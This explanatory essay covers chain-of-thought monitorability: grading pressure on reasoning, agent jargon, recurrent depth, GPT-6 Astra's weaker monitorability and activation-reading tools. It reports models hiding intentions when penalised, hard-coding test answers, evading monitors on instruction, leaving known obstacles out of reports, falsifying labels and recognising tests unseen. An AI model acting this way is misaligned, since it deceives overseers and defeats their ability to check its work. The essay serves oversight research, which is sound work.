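Since its first reasoning model, OpenAI has tried to follow a rule against grading the chain of thought. The case for the rule grew stronger in 2025, when Bowen Baker and colleagues found that penalising models for what they write there can teach them to hide their intentions instead of changing their behaviour. In terms of the example, OpenAI would rather have A, which writes strange text but has no incentive to make it false, than risk getting C.

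Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, brought together researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. They warn that rewarding a chain of thought for being short, inoffensive or in a certain style may make it less faithful. They also describe three ways for this pressure to arise without anyone grading the chain of thought:

- The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can change the reasoning too.
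- People who see the reasoning while rating answers may prefer answers with pleasant reasoning, and a grader trained on their ratings can pass on that preference.
- Developers may use a monitor to find and repair tasks that models have learned to cheat on. Over many training runs, the cheating that survives will tend to be the kind that the monitor misses.

But Korbak and colleagues do not want an unconditional ban. Grading the reasoning might make models reason more safely, and it would let developers supervise tasks whose results are hard to check. They think a developer might reasonably accept a slight loss of monitorability in return for a large improvement in a model's behaviour. They recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider returning to an earlier version of a model if its monitorability falls during training. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought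 monitorability* (2025) reported a set of such measurements five months later.

They make no recommendation on whether to show users the chain of thought. Users who see it could report problems, but their complaints might also push developers to make the reasoning look safe. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says this kind of pressure was the main reason the company hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview.

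OpenAI's rule has become harder to apply. According to Pachocki, models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, so it is less clear which text they should leave unsupervised. DeepSeek used a different rule for R1. It graded helpfulness only on the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but graded harmlessness on the reasoning as well.

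Supporters of grading can point out that ungraded reasoning is often hard to read. R1-Zero mixed languages and o3 developed its strange vocabulary, while Claude models, whose training may have shaped their reasoning, were notably easier to read in Jose's tests. Some researchers suspect that a model's language drifts unless its developer acts to prevent it.

The evidence for this pattern comes from only a few models, which differ in many other ways. Intervening in training also doesn't reliably make reasoning clearer. In Jose's tests, R1 scored only slightly better than R1-Zero (4.30 against 4.59, where lower is more legible), despite DeepSeek's efforts to make its reasoning readable. Researchers who studied o3 suspect that its repetitive loops came largely from later safety training, in which the model imitated selected chains of thought.

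### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic has a policy similar to OpenAI's but has not always followed it in training. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, Anthropic says that it does not train against monitoring of the chain of thought, with two exceptions. First, the model learned to imitate some text from earlier models' transcripts, and filters that could read the chain of thought helped select that text. Second, a technical error let the programs that calculate rewards access the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, which involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks and a small set of science and technology exercises. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

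Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) lists two earlier cases. Graders could see Claude Opus 4's chains of thought, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. A separate error in Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of the samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also covers the subject, and Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* sums up that section as describing reasoning exposed to grading pressure "Quite a Lot".

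Redwood Research thinks reading 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of examples are faulty, the chance that a sample of 100 contains none of them is about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error would probably have been missed, since a fault that affects one in 10,000 examples has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample that size. Redwood Research also suggests testing automatically whether changing only the chain of thought changes the reward. If it does, the grader can see the reasoning.

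Other causes may matter more than these accidents in explaining why Claude's reasoning looks the way it does. Mythos Preview learned partly from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic says the oldest of these had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning, so later models may have inherited a tidy style. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses Claude models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models. He attributes this largely to training that in effect acts on the chain of thought, which he thinks happens mainly because Claude doesn't sharply separate its thinking from its answers.

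It is therefore unclear how closely Claude resembles policy B or policy C. In one test, Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well, which suggests that the original wording did not contain a hidden code. But a paraphrase cannot restore what the model left out, and Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning. Claude's training also has not prevented all drift, as Mythos 5's card symbols and skull emojis show.

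### Grading only the report

Developers can also leave the chain of thought alone and train the model to write a clear report afterwards. The model can then use whatever notes help it solve the problem, and the reader gets ordinary prose. Kirchner and colleagues suggested a similar separation to reduce the legibility tax.

Policy C is a serious risk here, because a grader who sees only the report will reward a convincing false one. The grader needs to compare the report with something the model can't rewrite. For the date function, the team could test 50 hidden dates and give the report credit only if it is right about whether other dates work. If some of them fail, "Other dates still fail" would score higher than "I corrected the handling of months".

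The ungraded notes provide a second check. If the agent writes "5x exp pinned" in its notes but reports that it fixed the bug, the team knows that something is wrong. The team should use such discrepancies to improve the hidden tests, not to deduct reward. Deducting reward would amount to grading the chain of thought, and the agent could avoid the penalty by making its notes as misleading as its report.

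Training the report may still affect the notes because one network writes both. Having a separate model write the report, as Kim and Lee did with solutions, should reduce this effect. However, the second model has only the information the first one gives it, so if the notes omit the five dates, it will have to find the shortcut in the code.

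## Keeping a shared vocabulary in daily use

Most people who use AI systems can't retrain them, but if an agent's reports are hard to follow, they can tell it to write differently, have a second model rewrite its messages, or agree on what certain words mean. Many programmers tried these remedies in 2026 because coding agents had begun writing to them in a compressed jargon, which users nicknamed "Claudish" after Anthropic's Claude.

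### Claudish

Two of its best-known expressions are "gated on" and "load-bearing". If a release is gated on a test, it goes ahead only if the test passes. A load-bearing function is one that other parts of the program depend on. These terms are easy to learn, but whole sentences are harder to understand. A user at slhck.info quoted this one: "Cap the study-lifecycle handlers so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link". It probably means "Limit how long the code that manages a study can run, so that a frozen study can't block the direct link to it", but "cap" could also refer to the number of handlers.

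The blog post *Pairing with AI #2* (2026) has another example. While reviewing code that suggests alternative text, Claude Opus 5 wrote, "The suggestions are the product; the acknowledgment is garnish". This roughly means "Users need the suggestions. The acknowledgement is optional, so a failure to post it shouldn't stop the review." The blogger couldn't work out which part was the problem.

Unlike o3's strange vocabulary, Claudish appears in messages to people, and most of its words have an established technical meaning. Yuntian Deng, a University of Waterloo computer scientist who built a Claudish translator, reports in the university's *Q and A with the Experts* that many of the unfamiliar words came from different technical fields, and that Claude can combine terminology from more fields than any one person is likely to know. "Seam", for example, is an older programming term for a place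 where someone can change what a program does without editing the code there.

Deng has also noticed people in the technology industry picking up the expressions, and now says "byte-identical" too. According to Xataka's *Ha nacido el "Claudés"*, one startup founder was considering asking job applicants to translate a paragraph of Claudish. People who learn the jargon can read their agents' messages faster, but they get worse at judging whether anyone else could understand them. A team that works with agents all day should therefore test its reports on someone who doesn't.

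Some messages are hard to follow even when every word is familiar. The user at slhck.info had Claude revise a document, and a heading in the new version contained the words "the Cause and the Lever Were Misstated". Someone who hadn't read the old version couldn't know what it had stated. In *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic describes a similar problem, where after long tasks the model can write in dense shorthand and refer to thinking that the user never saw. Anthropic recommends telling it, "The vocabulary you built up while working is yours, not theirs". This suggests that some Claudish is working notes that ended up in the report.

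### What the companies have changed

By August 2026, Opus 5's prose was a leading complaint on two large forums for Claude users. The Daily Claude (2026), a newsletter that follows these forums, found three threads about the prose in 24 hours, and pointed out that a developer who only skims an agent's output is approving the work without reviewing it. Anthropic had just given its coding agent, Claude Code, a "Concise" setting that puts results first and leaves out preambles.

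Shorter text isn't necessarily clearer. In The Closing Window's *Opus 4.7 is Terse* (2026), a user says complex work became harder to follow after that model began writing less, and that instructing it to explain its reasoning and define its terms fixed the problem. In its own guide, Anthropic also tells the model to choose clarity over brevity, and recommends leaving out details that wouldn't change what the reader does next instead of squeezing everything into fragments.

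Anthropic also changed the standing instructions for Fable 5.1 in its consumer apps. It now asks the model for brief answers and bans the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", as Willison (2026) reported in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. The tutorial *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1* reproduces an instruction against "mannered prose" that Anthropic suggests for the same model. Under this instruction, the model should prefer a literal phrase to a metaphor, such as "a parameter worth varying" to "a dial worth turning".

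The next change came with a new model. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5, released in September, was easier to understand and put key information earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Two analyses measured its style:

- Graphite, a marketing agency, compared articles by ten models and by people on 9,974 topics. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports that the distance between the model's word frequencies and people's fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5. But 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns were still at least twice as common in the model's articles. In Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026), OpenAI's models are moving further from human word choice.
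- Arena, a site that compares models, found that the average sentence fell from 12.14 words to 10.03, while the average answer grew from 453 words to 481. Words such as "perhaps" and "probably" became much more common (menow.fr's *Claude Opus 5.5 écrit moins “comme une IA”*).

Neither analysis tested whether readers understood the text. "Gated on" is two ordinary words, so a model could use it constantly and still have overall word frequencies close to those of human writing.

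Evidence about particular expressions is weaker still. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) cites one user's count, in which "load-bearing" rose from 0.5 uses per 10,000 words in Opus 4.6 to 12.0 in Opus 4.7. Jadhav calls this thin evidence that the word became 24 times as common, but considers the complaints consistent enough to show a jump.

OpenAI has also made changes, though more to length than to vocabulary. Its *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* describes that older model as generally more concise than its predecessors. According to Xataka, Deng told a newsletter that the language of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was slowly becoming more like Claude's.

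### Three remedies for one sentence

An invented message shows how the remedies differ. Suppose the agent that hard-coded five dates reports: "Date parse green, gated on the pinned five; general path prob still dead." The agent means that the tests pass only because it hard-coded the answers for five dates, and that other dates probably still fail. The table gives a plausible bad result for each remedy.

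| Remedy | What the team might read | What the team could miss | How the team could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified English | "The date tests pass. The tests use five dates. Other dates fail." | Why the tests pass, and that the agent isn't sure about other dates | Ask why the tests pass and what the agent has checked |
| A second model | "Date handling works for five selected dates. The general code is probably no longer used." | The failure, because programmers also call unused code "dead" | Read the original message, or try a sixth date |
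| A glossary | The original message, with "gated on" defined as "happens only if" | The shortcut, if "pinned" isn't in the glossary | List the technical words that have no entry |

*ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English* is a restricted form of English for aircraft maintenance manuals. A European aerospace association developed it in the 1980s, at the airlines' request, so that mechanics who were not native speakers could follow the instructions. It has 53 writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 approved words. The blog post *Pairing with AI #2* describes turning part of it into an output style, a set of standing instructions for Claude Code. The post calls the effect after a few days "transformational" because the model had stopped inventing jargon and using several words for the same thing.

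That is one user's testimony, and the user also counts the lack of hedging as an improvement. In a report, a hedge may be the only sign that the agent has not checked something. Splitting a long sentence can also remove the "because" or "unless" that connected its parts.

Rewriting in this style doesn't remove every figure of speech either. One of the blogger's examples of a successful rewrite still includes "the spec keeps it honest", which probably means a test would fail if the behaviour changed.

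Because the agent writes only the simplified version, the team has no original to compare it with. The agent may also ignore the instruction. Jadhav says that Claude Code breaks rules against phrases it overuses, even after reading them, and the user at slhck.info found that asking for plain English didn't always work. Anthropic says that Fable 5 follows a short instruction well. These accounts concern different models, so they can all be right, and a team should retest its instructions after every update. The user of Opus 4.7 wrote tests for this purpose.

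A second model can rewrite the messages without affecting how the agent works. The plugin *claudish-to-english* does this with a model that runs on the user's computer by default. The plugin changes only the on-screen text, and the saved transcript keeps the original. When comparing the two, readers should check the numbers, the negations and words like "only". Deng's translator, ProgramAsWeights' *English ↔ Claudish*, uses very small models and works in both directions.

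A rewriter that sees only the message lacks the context to tell what "the pinned five" refers to. The agent is more likely to have that context, but Xataka notes that asking it to explain every message uses extra tokens, which cost money. Users of Fable 5 are better off asking what the result means than asking for the model's private reasoning, because Anthropic warns that a request to reproduce that reasoning can trigger a refusal.

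A glossary is most useful for words that a team needs to keep. mcp.directory's *Stop Claude from inventing jargon* recommends one but accepts that some engineering shorthand is legitimate. Entries have to be short enough that people will look them up and exact enough to settle a dispute. For "verified", the team could write "passes the five listed tests and 50 hidden dates".

The agent may still use the word in its old sense, and the glossary then makes the mistake harder to see because readers trust the definition. To check, the team can show the agent new cases and ask whether the word applies. Even with a glossary, the agent may not use the approved words. Aident AI's *Claude Code Translates Technical Terms in German?* describes an open bug report in which the agent kept replacing a project's fixed terms with German synonyms, despite glossaries and repeated instructions. The company suggests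 checking documents automatically for unapproved synonyms before saving them.

Some experimental evidence shows how to maintain a shared vocabulary, though only between models. In *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a small OpenAI model invented a code for eight coloured shapes over 200 rounds. The sender described a target with three symbols, and the receiver chose from four shapes. In the last 50 rounds, pairs that shared a public table of successful messages chose correctly 82.7% of the time. Pairs that could see only their last 20 rounds scored 66.0%, and pairs in which each model also kept its own list of codes scored 52.7%. The private lists filled with outdated and contradictory entries.

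This supports keeping one glossary for everyone, basing it on uses that worked, and deleting old entries. But there were only three runs of each kind, and private free-text notes did better in another version of the game, reaching 86.7%.

### Conventions between people and models

People who work together usually don't need a glossary for everything, because they settle on short names as they talk. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and models can do this with each other.

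Pairs of players used tangrams, ambiguous figures made of simple geometric shapes. One partner described a figure and the other had to pick it out of ten. The partners swapped roles every round, and after each round both saw the target and the figure that had been picked. They played 50 rounds, so each figure came up five times. The first experiment kept data from 109 students, who played with another student or with GPT-5 without knowing which. Copies of GPT-5 also played each other.

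| Pair | Correct at first | Correct at the end | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | From 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | From 58 to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 at the end |

Pairs of people and pairs of models both formed conventions, but only the people's were efficient. The models came to understand each other almost perfectly while still writing 56 words about a figure that two people might call "the ice skater". People mostly used comparisons like that one, while the models relied much more on geometry. In the mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't adopt. GPT-5 was also no more likely to repeat a description that had just worked for a human partner than one that had failed, although with another copy of itself, it was more likely to repeat the successful ones.

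In the second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Its exchanges with people became as short as those between two people, and slightly more accurate than before. But pairs of a person and GPT-5 were still much less accurate than human pairs, and the partners reused each other's words less. Pairs of GPT-5 with the same instructions were brief and accurate, although the researchers had developed the instructions by watching such pairs play.

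The remaining gap can't be due to length, since the descriptions were equally short. Jones and colleagues suggest that two partners also need similar ways of interpreting what they see. This is plausible, and it implies that telling an agent to be brief won't by itself create a shared vocabulary. The instruction may even hide the problem, since 59% of people who played with the instructed model in the second experiment thought it was human, despite the misunderstandings.

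The results may not carry over to reports about code, where both sides already share many technical terms, or to models newer than GPT-5, which dates from 2025 and was run at a low reasoning setting. Studies also disagree about which pairs succeed. Zeng and colleagues found that pairs of models failed too in a similar game where one partner always gave the descriptions. Vaduguru and colleagues trained models to be both successful and brief, and those models did form conventions with human listeners. This suggests that training can do more than an instruction, although the model always spoke and the person always listened.

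### Certifying words between agents

When agents report to other agents, a misunderstanding can go unnoticed for longer. One agent might tell another to flag "high-risk" cases, with each having a different idea of what counts as high risk. Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, propose testing words before agents rely on them:

1. Choose a set of concrete cases, such as posts that a content moderator might see.
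2. For each case, ask both agents whether the word applies. They can answer yes, no or neutral.
3. Record every answer in a public log that nobody can secretly alter.
4. Count the cases in which both agents gave a definite answer, and the contradictions among them.
5. Use these counts to calculate a cautious upper estimate of how often the agents contradict each other.
6. Certify the word if this estimate is low enough and the agents both gave definite answers often enough. For important decisions, the agents may use only certified words.

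The upper estimate allows for luck in the choice of cases. If the agents contradict each other in a share p of k comparisons, it is

u = [p + z²/2k + z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k),

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Suppose the limit is 5%. One contradiction in 100 comparisons gives an estimate of 4.4%, so the word passes. Two give 5.9%, so it fails. With no contradictions at all, the agents still need 52 comparisons, which means that rare words may fail simply for lack of data.

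A certified word can change its meaning when a developer updates one of the agents, so Schoenegger and colleagues repeat the test at intervals on new cases and withdraw any word that fails. To restore a word, they find the agent that has given more definite answers about it and have the other agent adopt its usage. They then test both agents again on new cases. The researchers call this procedure a sketch, and it favours the more established meaning, which isn't necessarily the better one.

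They first tried the method on simulated agents with six colour words.

| How much the agents differ | Contradictions using all words | Contradictions using certified words | Average number of words certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 of 6 |
| Moderately | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 of 6 |
| Greatly | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 of 6 |

The headline result, a 72–96% reduction in disagreement, comes from the last two rows. The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because 95 of the 100 runs in the last row certified no words. Certifying none is the right outcome when agents mean different things, but it leaves them no certified words to use. Even the agents with identical meanings, in the first row, lost about two of their six words.

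In a separate simulation, the researchers changed one agent's meanings partway through. Contradictions among the certified words rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Repeating the test brought the rate back to about 2% but reduced the vocabulary from 4.4 words to 3.5. Renegotiation then raised the vocabulary to 4.0 words.

The test with real language models was small. Schoenegger and colleagues trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter model to apply six moderation labels differently. Only "benign" and "sensitive" passed, so the agents lost "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", which a moderator could hardly do without. Contradictions fell from 5.3% to 2.6%, the reported 51% reduction, but the final check used 50 cases, so with two words the 2.6% represents at most two or three contradictions.

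The method also certifies words one at a time. Two agents might agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk", and Claudish is full of such compounds.

Agents can agree perfectly on how to use a word that people still misunderstand. If two copies of the coding agent both used "verified" to mean "the five tests pass", they would never contradict each other, so the word would be certified, but the team would still misread it. The public log could help, because a person who read it would find cases where both agents had said "verified" although a sixth date failed.

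A team can also run the test with a person in place of one of the agents. The person and the agent look at the same pieces of work, and each judges whether "verified" applies. Certifying the word at the 5% limit would take at least 52 judgments, but a single judgment can reveal a misunderstanding if the team picks a case where the five tests pass and another date fails.

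## Recovering reasoning that was never put into words

A model can reason in its activations without writing anything down, and a glossary or translator can't recover those steps because it needs text to work on. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does more of this unwritten reasoning than earlier models did. Anthropic has built a tool that turns activations into English, which could recover some of the missing reasoning if its translations are accurate.

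### Thinking between one word and the next

A language model is a stack of layers. To produce a token, it converts the text so far into numbers called activations, which each layer changes slightly. A layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can take before it produces a token. That token then becomes part of the input, and the model can use all its layers again.

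Suppose a model has to find an employee's manager, then that person's manager, and so on up the company. If each lookup takes 20 layers, a model with 60 layers can do three lookups before writing anything. To go further, it has to write down the third name, which a monitor can then read.

Developers can let a model do more reasoning before it writes by adding layers or by training it to do a lookup in 10 layers instead of 20. They can also use *recurrent depth*, also called a looped transformer, which passes the activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. If each lookup takes 20 layers, looping twice through 60 layers would allow six lookups. This takes more computation per token but no extra parameters, so a smaller and cheaper model can do more. A more radical design feeds activations back into the model in place of words for as long as it works on the problem.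 Researchers call this form of reasoning "neuralese".

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on work at Google DeepMind to measure how far these designs differ. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of operations, each depending on the one before, that a system can carry out without passing through readable text. For a standard model it is roughly

depth = layers × (4 log₂ w + log₂ n + 17),

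where w is how many numbers represent each token inside the network, n is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. The logarithms are there because a computer can add many numbers in pairs. Adding 8,192 numbers this way takes 13 rounds.

For a hypothetical model with 60 layers, w = 8,192 and n = 131,072, each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
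|---|---|
| 60 layers, used once | 5,160 |
| 60 layers, looped twice | 10,320 |
| 120 layers, used once | 10,320 |
| 60 layers, with 1,000 reasoning steps kept as activations | 5,160,000 |

According to Redwood Research, no openly available model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Looping a model twice therefore keeps its depth within the familiar range, while long reasoning in activations takes it far outside. Developers can calculate depth before they train a model, when they can still change the design.

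The measure captures only a model's opportunity to reason silently. Redwood Research counts text as readable if the model learned to write from human material, even if its writing later became garbled, so R1's "benz Sibelius" passage would count as readable. The measure also gives one DeepSeek model a high score, which Redwood Research attributes to a flaw in the definition.

### The alarm over GPT-6 Astra

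On 1 September 2026 the technology publication The Information reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. According to Hashim, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Some researchers objected on principle to any step that might weaken monitoring. They want a norm that no company gives up monitorability for performance, and that norm is hard to keep once a leading company has made an exception.

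Jakub Pachocki replied on X that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that the model uses recurrence. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), he and several colleagues criticise The Information for causing undue alarm and say that OpenAI limited the recurrence to keep the model's reasoning legible.

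If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is far from the bottom row of the table. GPT-4, released in 2023, could do so little in one step that later models had to start writing notes, and a model twice as deep still has to write down much of its reasoning. But Redwood Research estimates that doubling the depth equals years of ordinary growth in models that reason in text. The comparison also doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which someone would need to know to explain a change between the two.

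*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the episode, argues that some people read too much into the news about recurrent depth, but that the loss of monitorability is alarming. The loss does seem the better reason for concern, because OpenAI measured it directly.

### Shorter notes and empty ones

OpenAI used the tests by Guan and colleagues, in which a monitor answers questions about what another model did. In the main comparison, nobody asked Astra to hide anything. The monitor read the chain of thought alone, the actions and final answers alone, or everything.

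When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most chain lengths, and the gap narrowed as the chains got longer. It also generally did worse on Astra when it could read everything, but it did better on Astra when it saw only the actions and final answers.

Most of the gap in the first comparison comes from missing text. At the same medium effort setting, Astra writes much shorter chains of thought than Sol and more often leaves them empty or nearly empty. As a made-up example, suppose a monitor catches 80% of shortcuts when it has a chain of thought to read and none when it doesn't. If Sol leaves 5% of its chains of thought empty, the monitor catches 76% of its shortcuts. If Astra leaves 30% empty, the monitor catches only 56%, even though the chains of thought Astra does write are just as informative as Sol's.

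OpenAI therefore also compared chains of similar length. In three tests, including one on impossible coding tasks, the gap largely closed once the chains were long. It remained in two others, where something the researchers had added to the task shifted Astra's answers but the chain of thought gave a seemingly unrelated reason. Duzan and Stickland's monitor had the same trouble with casual remarks about airlines.

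Among short chains, the impossible coding tasks remained harder to monitor. OpenAI attributes most of this to where the monitor drew the line between suspicious and innocent, and some of it to Astra's wording. Astra often described a workaround as a normal way of dividing code into modules, while Sol more openly described it as getting around the constraint. OpenAI does not consider this clear evidence of deliberate concealment. In the date example, "I moved the expected results into a separate module" and "I hard-coded the five answers" could describe the same edit, but only the second is likely to make a reader suspicious.

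In a health test called Patient Opinion and an encoded version of the GPQA science questions, Astra's final answers were more likely than Sol's to acknowledge the material that OpenAI had added. OpenAI counts this as a clear improvement in faithfulness. Patient Opinion is also one of the two tests in which Astra's chain of thought remained less informative at greater length. A monitor that read only the chain of thought would therefore miss some disclosures that an ordinary user could see. Young found that openly available models, by contrast, disclosed more in their chains of thought than in their answers.

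Several other gains in this comparison were less meaningful. In one coding test, for example, the monitor wrongly suspected some of Sol's honest runs, which lowered Sol's score without making Astra any more open.

When OpenAI told models to evade monitoring, Astra succeeded more often than Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's successor is even better at this in some tests. It also quotes a finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting their work, which matters more to people who rely on everyday reports.

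When a model's notes are short or empty, developers can raise its reasoning effort. This costs more, and the extra text may be padding rather than the reasoning that decided the answer, as with much of DeepSeek-R1's deliberation on easy questions.

### Why models write less of it down

Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI is progressively losing its ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring. One of his three reasons is that reasoning is mixed with tools and messages, which makes it harder to apply OpenAI's rule against grading chains of thought.

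Models are also getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning. OpenAI tests this ability with instructions about style, such as using only lowercase letters in the chain of thought. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. Writing in lowercase is harmless, but a model that can control the style of its chain of thought may also be able to control what readers can learn from it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on Astra's chains of thought by grading them, and is still investigating why the ability grew so much during reinforcement learning.

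Pachocki's remaining reason is that better pretraining makes models more capable without written reasoning. When OpenAI prevented Astra from writing a chain of thought, Astra could still do many more tasks than earlier models. Some of these tasks required an immediate numerical answer, which left it nowhere else to write its working. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks Astra can complete this way may be ones that take a person about ten times as long as the tasks models could complete before.

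OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports this explanation. It relates silent reasoning to *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If p is always 1/8, the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining can do more without a chain of thought, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also give a model more control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor.

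draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and silent ability, and asks all the leading companies to publish how the two are related in their models. The correlation doesn't isolate the effect of better prediction, because models that predict text better are often also larger. It still gives companies a way to anticipate the problem, since they know a model's perplexity before they teach it to reason.

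This evidence also helps clarify the dispute over recurrent depth. Pachocki told critics that monitoring could get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture, and OpenAI is quite confident that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its notes. Both statements can be true even if recurrent depth helped Astra do more reasoning without writing it down. Redwood Research considers the cause of Astra's lower monitorability unclear, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. Giving up recurrent depth would probably solve only part of the problem, because better pretraining has a similar effect.

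OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses of monitorability beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. Pachocki hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that have direct access to a network's activations.

### Turning activations into English

A probe reads activations too, but it can answer only the question its makers trained it on, such as which of four options a model will choose. An investigator who doesn't know what to ask needs an open-ended description. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a way to produce one at Anthropic. A *natural language autoencoder* uses two language models and works like this:

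1. Researchers run the model they want to study and record an activation, which is a long list of numbers.
2. A first model, the *verbalizer*, receives the numbers and writes a description in English.
3. A second model, the *reconstructor*, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers.
4. Training adjusts both models to make the rebuilt numbers match the original ones more closely.

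Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains why the method uses a second model. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so there is no correct answer to check a description against. But researchers can measure whether the second model can reconstruct the activation from the description.

Suppose an activation consists of only three numbers, 2, −1 and 3, and the reconstructor produces 1.8, −0.7 and 2.6. One simple way to measure the error is to divide the sum of the squared differences, 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.29, by the sum of the original squares, 4 + 1 + 9 = 14, which gives about 2%. With a blank description, the reconstructor could only have guessed, so a small error shows that the description carries information about the activation.

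An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the autoencoder's descriptions helped Anthropic's researchers find the training data that caused this. The researchers also tested the autoencoder on a deliberately misaligned model. In their post, they report that AI agents investigating this model did better with the autoencoder than with the alternatives, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

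The second result is the better evidence, because the researchers knew what was wrong with the model and could tell whether an agent had found it. It shows that the descriptions are useful as leads, but not how often they are right, since an investigator can follow ten leads, discard nine and still find the fault.

### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Researchers can use such a tool to find out whether a model thinks it is being tested, which affects how strongly a good test result counts as evidence. OpenAI describes a simulated research task by Apollo Research in which Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra wrote in its chain of thought that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were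 not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

OpenAI tried to deal with the same problem when it compared Astra and Sol on real coding tasks. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI kept only cases where neither model had written anything suggesting it recognised a test. This is somewhat reassuring, but the filter can't remove cases where a model recognised the test and wrote nothing about it.

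Anthropic's researchers looked for such cases in Claude. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that Claude recognised it was being evaluated. The figure was under 1% in conversations with real users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. According to the post, nothing Claude says reveals this rate of recognition.

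Both percentages come from activations, so the difference between them is a difference between tests and ordinary use. The tool rarely reports a test when there isn't one, which is a good sign. The comparison would be stronger if the real conversations had also been programming tasks, because the translator may label a user's neat, self-contained bug report as a test.

The verbalizer is itself a copy of Claude and has probably learned what benchmark problems look like. If the activation contains enough information about the problem, the verbalizer may recognise the benchmark and write "this is an evaluation" even though the model under study never drew that conclusion. The 26% could therefore include the verbalizer's own inferences.

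### Can the translation be wrong?

Training rewards the descriptions for helping to rebuild numbers, so they need to be true only as far as truth improves the match. A description can include a false detail that barely affects the numbers, or leave out something small that decided what the model did. Suppose the agent with the broken date function is about to hard-code the five answers, and this plan accounts for 1% of an activation, measured as before. The verbalizer can give a silent account of the activation, describing dates, months and Python fluently but omitting the plan, and the reconstructor can still get within about 1% of the original.

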